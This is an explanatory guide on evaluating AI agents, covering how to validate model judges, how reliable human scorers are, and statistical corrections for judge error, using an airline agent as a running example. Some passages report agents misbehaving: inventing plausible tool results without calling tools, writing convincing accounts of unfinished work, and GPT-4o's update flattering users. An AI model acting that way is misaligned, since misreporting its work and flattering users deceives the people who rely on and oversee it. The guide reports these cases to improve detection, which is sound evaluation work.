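How accurate a model judge has to be depends on what the team does with the scores. Ranking agents requires the least accuracy, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient can still put them in the right order if it treats them all the same way. Ma and colleagues rescored every trial with Gemini and Qwen judges and got almost the same ranking, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, although those judges were more lenient. To report a success rate, a team also has to measure the judge's errors and correct for them. If the judge is the only protection against forbidden refunds,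 missing even a small share of them may be unacceptable.

Before relying on a judge, a team can test it as follows:

1. **Collect about 100 trials that people haven't scored yet.** A random sample shows how the judge does on typical work. If serious failures are rare, the team should add extra examples and report them separately. A judge that catches all of 30 serious failures could still be missing up to about 10% of them.
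2. **Have at least two people score every trial independently.** They should see the policy and the final state of the database, but not the judge's verdicts.
3. **Run the finished judge once on these trials.** Any later change to its instructions calls for new trials.
4. **Count false passes and false fails separately,** for each kind of failure, and calculate kappa.
5. **Compare the judge with simpler graders.** One should pass everything, and another should be a basic code check like Im's. If the judge does no better than these, the team doesn't need it for that job.
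6. **Compare it with the people.** If two experts agree on 85% of trials, it makes little sense to demand 95% from a judge.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a model can replace human scorers. For each human scorer, it compares how well the model and that person agree with the other scorers. The model wins the comparison if it is not worse than the person by more than a fixed margin, which reflects the model's lower cost. If the model wins at least half of these comparisons, the test supports using it in place of the human scorers.

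*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea for teams whose scorers each read different trials. It checks whether agreement within a mixed group of people and models is about as good as agreement among people alone. It also recommends testing the model separately for each kind of task. The test can't detect mistakes that the model and the people both make.

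## How far can human scores be trusted?

Every check on a model judge so far has treated people's verdicts as the standard. People make mistakes too, and how to catch them depends on what the people are doing. Scoring an agent by hand involves three jobs:

- deciding what counts as success, for example whether an agent that refuses to cancel Emma Kim's booking must also tell her why;
- labelling trials, which means applying that decision to one log after another;
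- noticing failures that nobody has listed, such as an agent that reads out another customer's address.

A second opinion is most useful for checking labels. If two people apply the same rule to the same trial and reach different verdicts, either one of them made a mistake or the rule is unclear. A second opinion is less useful for checking whether the rule is a good one, because two airline managers may agree on a clear rule that serves customers badly. A second reader may also spot unlisted failures that the first missed, but if neither finds any, both may have missed the same thing.

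Even experts' lists of failures can be incomplete. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested model judges on logs in which experts had already marked 570 errors. The judges also flagged problems that the experts hadn't marked, and when the researchers checked these by hand, they found real errors among them.

### A procedure for human review

Husain and Shankar describe most of the following procedure, and Dubois and colleagues add advice on choosing logs.

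1. Read a sample of logs and write free notes on whatever goes wrong. Husain and Shankar recommend at least 100 logs, continuing until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. They start with the first failure in each log, because it often causes the later ones. Dubois and colleagues suggest including trials that nearly ran out of steps, and tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails.
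2. Group the notes and count each group. "Wrong tone for investor" and "too casual for luxury buyer" are probably the same fault. Once a person has written notes on 30 to 50 logs, a model can suggest groups for that person to correct.
3. Turn each group into a pass or fail question, with examples of both. For Kim's trial, one question could be "Does the reason the agent gave match the policy?"
4. Have two people label the same trials without seeing each other's labels or a model judge's verdict.
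5. Calculate Cohen's kappa for each question separately, because an overall figure can hide one bad question among several good ones.
6. Discuss the disagreements and write down each decision. Some will be slips, and others will come from evidence that only one person noticed. The rest show where the rubric is unclear.
7. Revise the rubric, relabel any trials that the change affects, and test the new version on fresh trials.

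The agreement figure has to come from the independent labels, because two people who have just talked through a trial will usually agree about it, even if the rubric is still unclear. Husain and Shankar typically repeat the review every two to four weeks, with at least 100 new logs each time, and also after any major change to the agent.

### Pass or fail, or marks out of five?

Husain and Shankar prefer pass or fail scoring to a scale from 1 to 5. People disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and they often choose the middle score when they are unsure. With pass or fail, they have to decide, and they can answer faster.

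They also say that differences in marks take more trials to detect, but this depends on the scorers. If people use a scale consistently, marks give more information than a pass or fail result, so fewer trials can be enough to detect a difference.

People often use rating scales inconsistently. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities. The typical expert's rating was 0.87 points away from the group's consensus, so one expert's 3 may mean the same as another's 4. Percentage scores can be even less consistent. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), two people grading the same answer gave scores within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time.

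The main drawback of pass-or-fail scoring is that it treats small and serious faults alike. Husain and Shankar address this by asking several narrow questions. Instead of rating accuracy from 1 to 5, a reviewer can record that an answer included four of the five expected facts. An airline can ask separately whether the agent cancelled the right trip and whether it was polite.

### One expert or several

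Husain and Shankar advise giving one expert the final say, which settles disputes quickly. They add that if a team needs five experts to judge one conversation, its product may be trying to do too much.

When a team relies on one expert's scores, nobody can measure that expert's mistakes. If the expert overlooks a fault, it never enters the rubric, and a model judge adjusted to match the expert's labels will probably overlook it too. The expert's standards may also change over several months without anyone noticing.

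A team can keep one expert responsible for the rules and still check the labels. In *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, a second person independently labeled a random 15% of the trials. The expert can also relabel some old trials without seeing the earlier verdicts. This shows whether the expert is consistent, though not whether the verdicts are right.

### People agree more about results than about causes

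In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work out what the parts of a small neural network do. An agent forms a hypothesis about a part, plans an experiment to test it, then describes the part and the whole network's task.

Two graduate students rated the work without knowing which model had produced it. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the agent had identified the network's task, with a kappa of 0.96. Their kappa was 0.80 for the descriptions of individual parts, but only 0.46 for whether the planned experiment would properly test the idea, and 0.37 for the same question in a smaller set covering more models. They used a three-point scale for both the descriptions and the plans, so the number of points doesn't explain the lower agreement on plans. Khan and colleagues left the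 soundness of plans out of their benchmark's official measures.

Four other studies fit this pattern. Raters in *MKA* (2026) checked professional work against factual criteria, such as whether a calculated value was correct. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students used screenshots and lists of actions to judge whether an agent had completed a computer task. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) looked for errors in every step of 50 failed trials. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), students chose the one step that had caused each failure.

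| Question | Study | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the work meet this factual criterion?** | *MKA* | 99.8% |
| **Did the agent identify the network's task?** | Khan and colleagues | kappa 0.96 |
| **Did the agent complete the task?** | *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | kappa 0.77 to 0.88 |
| **Is this step an error?** | *TRAJDEBUG* | kappa 0.54 |
| **Would this plan test the idea?** | Khan and colleagues | kappa 0.37 to 0.46 |
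| **Which step caused the failure?** | *LongRCA Bench* | 40.3% chose the same step |

The studies used different logs and different measures of agreement, so the exact order of the rows means little. But naming the cause of a failure takes more judgment than checking whether a reservation exists, because the reviewer has to consider what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In *LongRCA Bench*, 38.1% of the paired answers were more than 20 steps apart.

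Jia and colleagues had people grade 117 logs on six qualities, including the agent's plan, choice of tools and efficiency. The graders agreed about 70% of the time on one half of the logs and 67% on the other. A team can therefore trust human verdicts on whether a trial succeeded more than a chart of why trials fail.

### People change their standards as they read

Even one person's labels may not all follow the same rule, a problem called criteria drift. The best-known evidence for it comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study led by Shankar. Nine people who build products with language models graded a model's answers with a thumbs up or down. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other named things from a tweet.

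Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad answer they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. Another participant had a rule against hashtags, but wasn't sure whether it allowed "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike".

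One participant twice gave a failing grade to an answer that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Several participants also doubted their ability to judge some criteria, such as a word limit, which software can check more reliably.

According to the study, criteria may never fully settle, because people form them in response to the answers they see. The evidence is limited, since each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool and the answers were a few lines long. Experienced reviewers with a written policy may change their minds less often.

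Changing a rule can improve it when someone has learned something about the task, such as that a good answer may include "Nike", but it lowers the standard when someone passes weaker answers because the model keeps producing them. A team can tell these apart more easily if it records the reason for each change. It also has to relabel the earlier trials, or its success rate will mix two definitions of success. Some rules should stay the same whatever the agent does. For example, the airline's policy forbids cancelling bookings like Kim's, even if many agents do it.

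### Long logs

In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, the logs of failed trials averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens. That is roughly 49,000 English words, which would take more than three hours to read at 240 words a minute. Reading 100 such logs in full would take a reviewer about two months of full-time work.

People look for shortcuts when checking takes this long. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. At first, most tried to grade every test themselves and compare the results. They later found it more realistic to check only some tests. Some skimmed the answers, and some chose the tests that were easiest or most enjoyable to check.

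This is evidence that a heavy workload changes what people check, but it doesn't show how quickly their accuracy falls as they tire. A team can measure that by adding a few trials with known answers at the start and end of each session. Software should also choose the trials at random, so reviewers can't avoid the difficult ones.

### Convincing accounts of wrong work

Annotators can agree closely and still be wrong. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), three annotators labeled 100 trials with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. All three gave the same verdict on 91 trials, and their kappa was 0.88.

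Gurram also wrote a code check that compared each agent's tool calls, changes and answer with what the tools should have returned. It could score 85 of the trials, and it disagreed with the majority of the annotators on 18. Gurram then compared those 18 with the tools' actual results, which supported the check in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two were ambiguous.

In eight of the 18 cases, the agent used no tool but described a plausible result. In four others, it correctly refused to do something, such as booking a calendar slot that was already taken, but the annotators marked the refusal as a failure.

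The annotators had little chance of catching such errors, because their answer key contained descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" instead of the correct temperature. The study is therefore stronger evidence that annotators lacked information than that they were gullible. Gurram also judged the disagreements alone and had a personal interest in the check. Still, the result shows that people can agree closely because they share the same faulty evidence.

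Human scorers can also fail to recognise when an AI system has complied. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), from a small independent laboratory, ten volunteers judged from text alone whether a system had followed instructions about how to do its work. The judging was deliberately hard, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.13). The majority recognised none of the 15 responses that had complied.

Statements that are true but misleading are especially hard to label. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analysed conversations in which a person or a model tried to persuade someone to choose an answer. Raters agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category, with a kappa of 0.36.

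None of these results separates the effect of fluent writing from that of missing evidence. An experimenter could separate them by pairing the same wrong outcome with a polished message for some reviewers and a clumsy one for others. Meanwhile, reviewers can protect themselves by checking the database before they read the agent's closing message.

### Seeing the model's verdict first

Many teams try to save time by having a model label the trials and a person approve or correct the labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this by asking 410 online workers to match quotations from community discussions to a list of themes. Only some of the workers saw a model's suggestions.

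Without suggestions, the majority of the workers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen, compared with 81% to 87% with suggestions. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect. The workers felt more confident but were no faster.

GPT-4 also scored higher against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the independent human labels, even though its answers were the same in both comparisons. A team that tests a judge this way is partly measuring the judge's influence on the labelers.

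The task was subjective, so the suggestions may sometimes have reminded workers of a theme they had overlooked. The workers were also not specialists, and Dong and colleagues found that experts were less easily influenced. After rating the teaching videos alone, their 12 experts saw a model's scores and reasons, and a warning that the model could be wrong. The researchers had secretly changed some scores by at least two points.

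The experts tended to agree less with the altered scores. Their ratings would have ranked an accurate score above an altered one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On unaltered scores, seeing the model's view also reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the person who set the correct scores had also seen the model's comments, which may account for some of the improvement. The researchers used only errors that an expert could confirm from the video, so the experts might miss more errors in ordinary use.

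A model's draft can raise agreement between two people because both start from the same text. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for coding agents' trials before two people reviewed each failed one. The reviewers' agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.78 and 0.94, but no group labelled the trials unaided, so we can't tell how much of that agreement came from the shared draft. The safest approach is to save each person's own verdict before showing them the model's, and to use only those initial verdicts when testing an automated judge.

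### Work beyond the reviewer's skill

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that non-specialists can't reliably judge work such as health advice or analysis of a political crisis. Someone without medical training can check that an answer is clear and cites its sources, but may miss a dangerous dose.

Using experts helps with this problem, but experts disagree too. The professionals who compared pieces of work for GDPval spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed with each other 71% of the time (Patwardhan et al.). In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for skill in resolving conflicts and managing projects. Even after several rounds of practice together, their kappa was only 0.45 to 0.64. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three reviewers with PhD-level training scored 280 pieces of AI-assisted social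 science and agreed slightly more, with an average kappa of 0.67.

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared research plans from agents with and without extra instructions for medical work. Experts' scores for the same plan differed by more than the average difference between the two kinds of agent, so the scores couldn't establish which kind was better. The study recommends using more experts, training them with examples, and scoring factual accuracy separately from the choice of method.

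Experts can reasonably disagree, since two good lawyers may prefer different contracts. Averaging their scores would hide the disagreement, so a team should record both scores and the reasons for them.

### How to make human scores more reliable

Narrower questions probably help most. The raters in *MKA* agreed almost perfectly because each criterion specified a fact, a required field or a range of acceptable values. Such specific criteria also shift the difficult judgement to whoever writes them. A report can include every required figure and still give bad advice, so someone also has to check whether the criteria cover what matters.

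Reviewers also need the right materials. For *CodeTracer*, each annotator reviewed every trial of a given task, with the reference solution and access to the software environment. They reached a kappa of 0.73 on which step was critical, which is high for that kind of question. But the annotators also wrote the paper, so they may have agreed partly because they had developed the labels together.

Better software can reduce how much reviewers have to read. Husain and Shankar recommend that teams build their own review screen that shows the result beside the log and hides minor details until the reviewer opens them. For Kim's trial, the screen could show her reservation, the four grounds for cancelling and the conversation together. *Annotrace* (2026) describes a tool that converts six log formats into one layout, so people can attach answers to individual steps. According to the paper, products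 such as LangSmith, Langfuse and Phoenix display logs well but were not built for this kind of labelling.

A model can also direct reviewers to the important parts of a log. In *SearchAuditor*, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested the location and type of each error, and a person checked each suggestion. This saves time, but reviewers may accept the suggestions too readily, and those who read only the suggested parts will miss errors elsewhere. *LongRCA Bench* was more cautious and used a model to summarise what happened in the log without saying what caused the failure. With either method, people should read some logs in full without help to find out what the model misses.

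### What agreement with people proves

If human labels contain mistakes, a judge's agreement with them is an imperfect measure of its accuracy, and a worse judge can look better than a good one. Suppose people mislabel 10 of 100 trials. A judge that makes no mistakes will agree with them on 90, while a judge that makes the same ten mistakes will agree on all 100.

The rate at which people agree with each other isn't an upper limit for a judge either. If two people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 82% of trials:

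0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If every GDPval comparison had one right answer and experts made mistakes independently, experts who agree 71% of the time would each be right about 82% of the time. A perfect grader would then agree with each expert about 82% of the time. The GDPval team's automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The highest agreement a grader could reach is uncertain, because experts can have good reasons to prefer different work and their mistakes may not be independent.

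In Gurram's study, the code check had a kappa of only 0.53 with the human majority, while the best of 17 model-judge set-ups reached 0.72 on a slightly larger set of the same trials. A tester who chose the grader that agreed most with people would have picked the model judge, although the evidence supported the code check in nearly every case where it disagreed with people.

When an automated judge and a person disagree, a reviewer should compare both verdicts with the evidence, preferably without knowing which is which. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the trials on which they agree, because mistakes that both made will not show up as disagreements.

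## How to combine human and automatic scores

A team may have 2,000 trials to score but only enough time for people to read about 200. The team can assign each grader the work that grader does best, then use the human labels to measure and correct the model judge's mistakes.

### Who scores what

Anthropic generally recommends scoring with code first, then with model judges, and using people mainly to check the judges. It also recommends running automated tests every time the agent or its model changes. After release, it recommends monitoring for problems that no test task covered, and having people read a sample of logs every week. An A/B test can also confirm a large change at this stage.

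At Emma Kim's airline, code would check the reservation and a model would judge the agent's explanation. A person would label a sample of trials to test both graders. They would also decide cases the policy leaves unclear, such as whether the insurance covers an unusual reason for cancelling.

Descript judges its video-editing agent on whether it avoids breaking things, does what the user asked, and does it well. The company regularly runs separate sets of tests for quality and regressions, which makes the scores easier to interpret. A 30% pass rate may be fine on hard new tasks, but an agent should still pass nearly all the tasks it used to pass. A drop from 99% to 95% on those older tasks is a warning sign, and averaging the two sets could hide it.

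Bolt, whose agent builds apps, started building tests later, when the agent already had many users, and the work took three months. The team now uses software to check the agent's code without running it, has other agents try out the finished apps in a browser, and uses model judges to check whether the agent followed instructions. These graders are worth combining because they look at different evidence, but Anthropic gives no figures for how many faults each one catches.

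### When every layer misses the same fault

Anthropic compares combining human and automatic scoring to stacking slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a fault that gets through one slice should be stopped by another. A second grader helps only to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses. If two graders each miss 20% of bad trials and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of bad trials get past both. If they miss the same trials, 20% get past both, the same as with one grader.

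Human and automated checks can all miss the same bug, as happened with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic changed the agent to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The agent was supposed to drop its old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, and it became forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product and trial use by staff. Users noticed the problem, and Anthropic then needed more than a week to find the cause.

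The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were also using different builds from the public. So the many layers apparently all had the same gap.

In April, Anthropic told the agent to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of testing found no regressions. After users complained about quality, engineers ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. In this case the team needed more varied tasks for its existing grader rather than another kind of grader.

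OpenAI had a similar failure with a chatbot in April 2025, when an updated version of GPT-4o flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update did well in automated tests and that the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

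No test before the release specifically measured flattery. The trial with users was also a poor safeguard, because it counted thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of feedback used to train the update. A model that has learned to please users will tend to get good ratings from them. Only the human testers sensed the problem, and OpenAI gave their judgment less weight than the numerical results.

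Adding more model judges is an especially weak way to layer checks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, because the nine made many of the same mistakes. Going beyond five judges hardly helped.

A team can use a collection of known failures to measure how often its graders miss the same ones. Suppose that in 50 bad trials a code check misses 10 and a judge misses 15. If their misses were unrelated, they would have about three in common. If they have nine in common, the graders share a blind spot. The collection has to include failures that users reported, because a set of only the failures the graders found can't contain any that they all missed.

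### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Human labels can also correct a judge's overall score, even though most trials have no label. The judge passes two groups of trials, good ones that it recognises and bad ones that it wrongly accepts. Call the share of good trials it passes the true-pass rate, and the share of bad trials it passes the false-pass rate. Then:

observed rate = true rate × true-pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

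The observed rate is the share of all trials that the judge passes, and the true rate is the share that are really good. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 2,000 trials. People also label 200 more trials, chosen at random from the same agent's work, and the judge scores those too:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
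|---|---|---|---|
| **People pass** | 138 | 7 | 145 |
| **People fail** | 22 | 33 | 55 |

The true-pass rate is 138/145, or 95.2%, and the false-pass rate is 22/55, or 40%. The corrected score is:

(0.80 − 0.40) / (0.952 − 0.40) = 72.5%

The judge's own score was 7.5 points too high because the judge accepted 22 bad trials and rejected only seven good ones.

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges and shows how to calculate a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the judge passes good and bad trials equally often, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. If the two rates are close, small errors in estimating either one can change the result a lot.

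### The difference estimator

There is a simpler method that doesn't need the two error rates. Score each trial 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then calculate:

true rate ≈ the judge's average on all the unlabelled trials + the average of (human score − judge score) on the labelled trials

In the example, the human score is one point lower than the judge's on 22 trials, one point higher on 7, and the same on the other 171. The average gap is −15/200, or −7.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 80% − 7.5% = 72.5%.

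Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended this idea to many other statistics, such as medians and regression coefficients. They point out that for a simple average it is the difference estimator, which survey researchers already knew. Its standard error is:

√(variance of the judge's scores / number of unlabelled trials + variance of the gaps / number of labelled trials)

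Here the variances are 0.16 and 0.139, so the standard error is √(0.16/2,000 + 0.139/200), or about 2.8 percentage points. (If the 200 labelled trials were part of the 2,000, it would be about 2.7.)

A tuned version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight:

true rate ≈ human average on the labelled trials + weight × (judge's average on the unlabelled trials − judge's average on the labelled trials)

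A weight of 1 gives the ordinary difference estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With an inaccurate judge, the ordinary estimator can be less precise than the human labels alone, so *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to choose the weight from the data. In the example, the best weight is about 0.63.

### How much the judge adds

All the corrected methods give 72.5%, but with different precision:

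| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge alone** | 80% | 0.9 points | ±1.8 |
| **200 human labels alone** | 72.5% | 3.2 points | ±6.2 |
| **Correction from error rates** | 72.5% | 4.4 points | ±8.5 |
| **Difference estimator** | 72.5% | 2.8 points | ±5.5 |
| **Tuned difference estimator** | 72.5% | 2.6 points | ±5.0 |

Using the automatic judge alone gives the smallest margin of error but is the only method that gives a wrong answer. The margin accounts for chance in which trials were sampled, but not for the judge wrongly passing bad trials.

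Most of the benefit comes from the human labels, which remove the 7.5-point bias. The judge's 2,000 verdicts reduce the standard error only from 3.2 to 2.8 points. A team could get the same precision by labelling about 57 more trials by hand, which would take less than five hours at five minutes each. Running the judge on more trials would hardly help, because with the ordinary difference estimator even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 2.6 points.

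A better judge would help much more. If it disagreed with people on only 10 of the 200 labelled trials, five in each direction, the standard error would fall to about 1.9 points. Human scoring alone would need about 570 labels in total to reach the same standard error.

The estimates agree because the judge passed 80% of both the labelled and the unlabelled trials. If it had passed 83% of the unlabelled ones, the labelled sample would probably contain slightly too few good trials. The difference estimator would then give 75.5% and the tuned version about 74%, while the human labels alone would still give 72.5%.

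The error-rate correction does worst here because its false-pass rate comes from only 55 bad trials, and dividing by 0.55 enlarges any error. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with large random samples the difference estimator is always more precise than this correction unless the judge is perfect. They also tried the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, labelling a random 10% of each set of 414 to 494 comparisons. The tuned estimator's 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide, while the error-rate correction's averaged 76 to 96, which is almost useless. The judge's uncorrected intervals were narrow, but for some pairs of models they never contained the true answer in 1,000 random splits of the data.

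Lee and colleagues examined when their correction works better than using the same labels for human scoring alone. For the correction to be better, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad work has to be right at least 85% of the time, even with unlimited trials to judge. None of the seven judges they tested on similar chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The small model GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

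The tuned difference estimator is therefore the better choice for a team that can label a random sample of the trials it wants to score. The correction from error rates has an advantage only when the labels are older than the trials.

### What the corrections assume

Both methods treat the human verdicts as correct, so any mistakes in them carry over into the corrected score. The verdicts must come from trials that nobody used to write or adjust the judge's instructions.

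The standard errors above assume independent trials, so a team that repeats tasks should calculate them over tasks, not individual trials. Before seeing any results, the team should also decide how many trials to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume earlier results don't influence which items people compare or label next, although newer versions relax this assumption.

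The difference estimator assumes that the average gap between human and judge scores is the same in the labelled trials as in the others. Choosing the labelled trials at random ensures this, apart from chance differences. The error-rate correction assumes only that the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates are the same in both sets, so the share of good trials can differ.

Suppose the team reuses its 200 labels a month later, when customers have started asking for harder things and the agent's true success rate has fallen to 60%:

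| | Judge's score | Correction from error rates | Difference estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The judge's error rates haven't changed** | 73.1% | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| **The false-pass rate has risen from 40% to 60%** | 81.1% | 74.5% | 73.6% |

In the first row, the error-rate correction gives the right answer and the difference estimator is 5.6 points too high. Lee and colleagues recommend the older formula for this situation. In the second row, both methods show a small improvement even though the agent has become much worse. The false-pass rate could rise like this if a new version of the agent wrote more convincing messages about work it hadn't done.

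### Reusing labels from another agent

The second row describes a realistic danger when a team compares two agents. Fiedler (2026) tested it in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but one judge's raw scores made it look 12.7 points worse. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased the false gap to 33 points, with a margin of error that firmly excluded zero.

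The judge had trouble telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's true-pass rate was only 9 points higher than its false-pass rate on Gemma's answers, compared with 38 points on Qwen's. With separate labels for each model, the tuned difference estimator correctly put Gemma ahead, but the estimated lead of 14.9 points was still far too large.

Fiedler recommends calculating the gap between the true-pass and false-pass rates for each model, with a margin of error. A small gap means the judge is poor, and very different gaps mean the models can't share labels. Similar gaps don't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the data were consistent with equal gaps, but the shared correction still made Gemma look 8.9 points worse when the two models were practically equal.

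The test used single answers, not agents. Agents can differ more in how they describe their work, so there is little reason to expect a judge to score them more evenly. To compare two agents on corrected scores, people should label a sample from each.

A reader can assess a corrected score if the team reports:

- the judge's raw score as well as the corrected one, and the method of correction;
- the number of human labels, how the team chose the trials, and which agent produced them;
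- the true-pass and false-pass rates for each agent;
- a margin of error that includes the uncertainty from the human labels.

### Finding rare failures

Random samples are good for estimating a success rate but poor for finding rare failures. If an agent issues a wrong refund in 0.5% of its runs, the chance that 200 random trials include at least one is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63%

If an agent fails in 1 of every 200 runs, a team that reads 200 logs has more than a one-in-three chance of finding no failures. It would need to read about 600 logs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Finding none in 200 is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

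Reviewing more of the trials that an automatic grader has flagged makes the search faster. Suppose an airline's agent has 10,000 conversations and makes 50 wrong refunds. A judge flags 400 conversations, including 40 of the 50. Reviewers have time for 200, and choose half of them at random from the flagged conversations and half from the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversations** | 400 | 9,600 |
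| **Wrong refunds (unknown to the reviewers)** | 40 | 10 |
| **Conversations reviewed** | 100 | 100 |
| **Wrong refunds a typical review finds** | 10 | 0 |
| **Conversations that each reviewed one represents** | 4 | 96 |

A typical review of 200 conversations finds ten wrong refunds, compared with one in a random sample of the same size. Ten in 200 is 5%, ten times the real rate, because the reviewers looked where failures were likely. To estimate the real rate, they have to weight each result by the number of conversations it represents. Each conversation reviewed from the group where failures were likely represents 4, and each of the others represents 96. That gives 10 × 4 + 0 × 96 = 40 wrong refunds in 10,000 conversations, or 0.4%.

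The weighted estimate is right on average, but any one review can be far off. About one review in ten will include a wrong refund that the judge missed. That case counts as 96, which raises the estimate to 136, or 1.4%. When reviewers find none among the 100 unflagged conversations, the other 9,600 could plausibly contain as many as 280 wrong refunds. Combining several weeks of samples will narrow this range if the agent and its judge stay the same.

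Dubois and colleagues also advise reviewing trials that a scanner hasn't flagged, because reviewers can't find what it misses by reading only the trials it flags. They suggest sampling important but uncommon situations more heavily. For example, if 5% of a chatbot's conversations involve a mental-health crisis, those conversations should make up more than 5% of what reviewers read.

The same weights work with the difference estimator. Chen and colleagues give a general formula that weights each gap between the human and judge scores in inverse proportion to the trial's chance of being chosen. The team therefore has to record that chance when it draws the sample. Logs that someone picked because they looked interesting can reveal new faults, but they can't go into the estimate because nobody knows how likely they were to be picked.

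Estimating the judge's false-pass rate from flagged trials alone would also be a mistake. If a flag means the judge failed the trial, no flagged trial can be a false pass.

### A schedule for one team

Suppose four people run the airline's agent, and one of them, an experienced customer-service manager, has the final say on what counts as success. They have 100 test tasks, code that checks changes to bookings and refunds, and a model that scores the agent's explanations.

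**On every change** to the instructions, tools, model or scaffold, the harness runs all 100 tasks several times on both the old and new versions. The code checks and the judge score every trial. Any new forbidden refund or cancellation stops the change until someone reads the log. The tasks should cover all the agent's main jobs, even when the change seems small. After its 25-word rule went wrong, Anthropic decided to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and to remove lines one at a time to see what each does.

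**Before a major release**, the team adds human scores:

1. People label 200 random trials of the new version, following the same independent procedure as for earlier labels. The team uses them to correct the judge's score.
2. The manager spends an afternoon using the version that customers will get, including old conversations that a customer reopens. Any concern goes in writing to whoever approves the release. OpenAI decided after its failed update that such concerns could block a launch even when the numbers look good.
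3. The new version goes to a small share of customers first, for long enough that slow problems can appear.

The 200 labels are too few to detect a small regression. If the old version has its own 200 labels and the judge is like the one in the example, the margin of error on the difference between the two versions' scores is about 8 points, so a 3-point drop could easily go unnoticed. The code checks on matched tasks are better for detecting small changes, provided the tasks include the kind of work that has got worse.

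Every week, people read 50 random live conversations, 50 that the judge or a code check has flagged, and every serious complaint. At five minutes each, the 100 conversations take a little over eight hours, which the team can share. The team turns new kinds of failure into test tasks. After four weeks, it has labeled 200 random conversations, enough to recalculate the judge's error rates and the live success rate if the agent hasn't changed during that time.

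Privacy rules can make this harder. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes an account of an earlier case in which Anthropic's tests missed a decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy controls then limited which conversations engineers could examine. The airline should decide who may read customers' logs before it needs to read them.

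Some changes make the old human labels useless for correcting a new score, and others only require the team to run software again:

| What has changed | What the team has to do |
|---|---|
| **The agent's model, instructions, tools or scaffold** | Label a new random sample before reporting a corrected score |
| **The judge's model or instructions** | Run the new judge on the old labelled trials. New labels are necessary only if someone used the old ones to write its instructions |
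| **A code check** | Run it again on saved trials and read those whose result changed |
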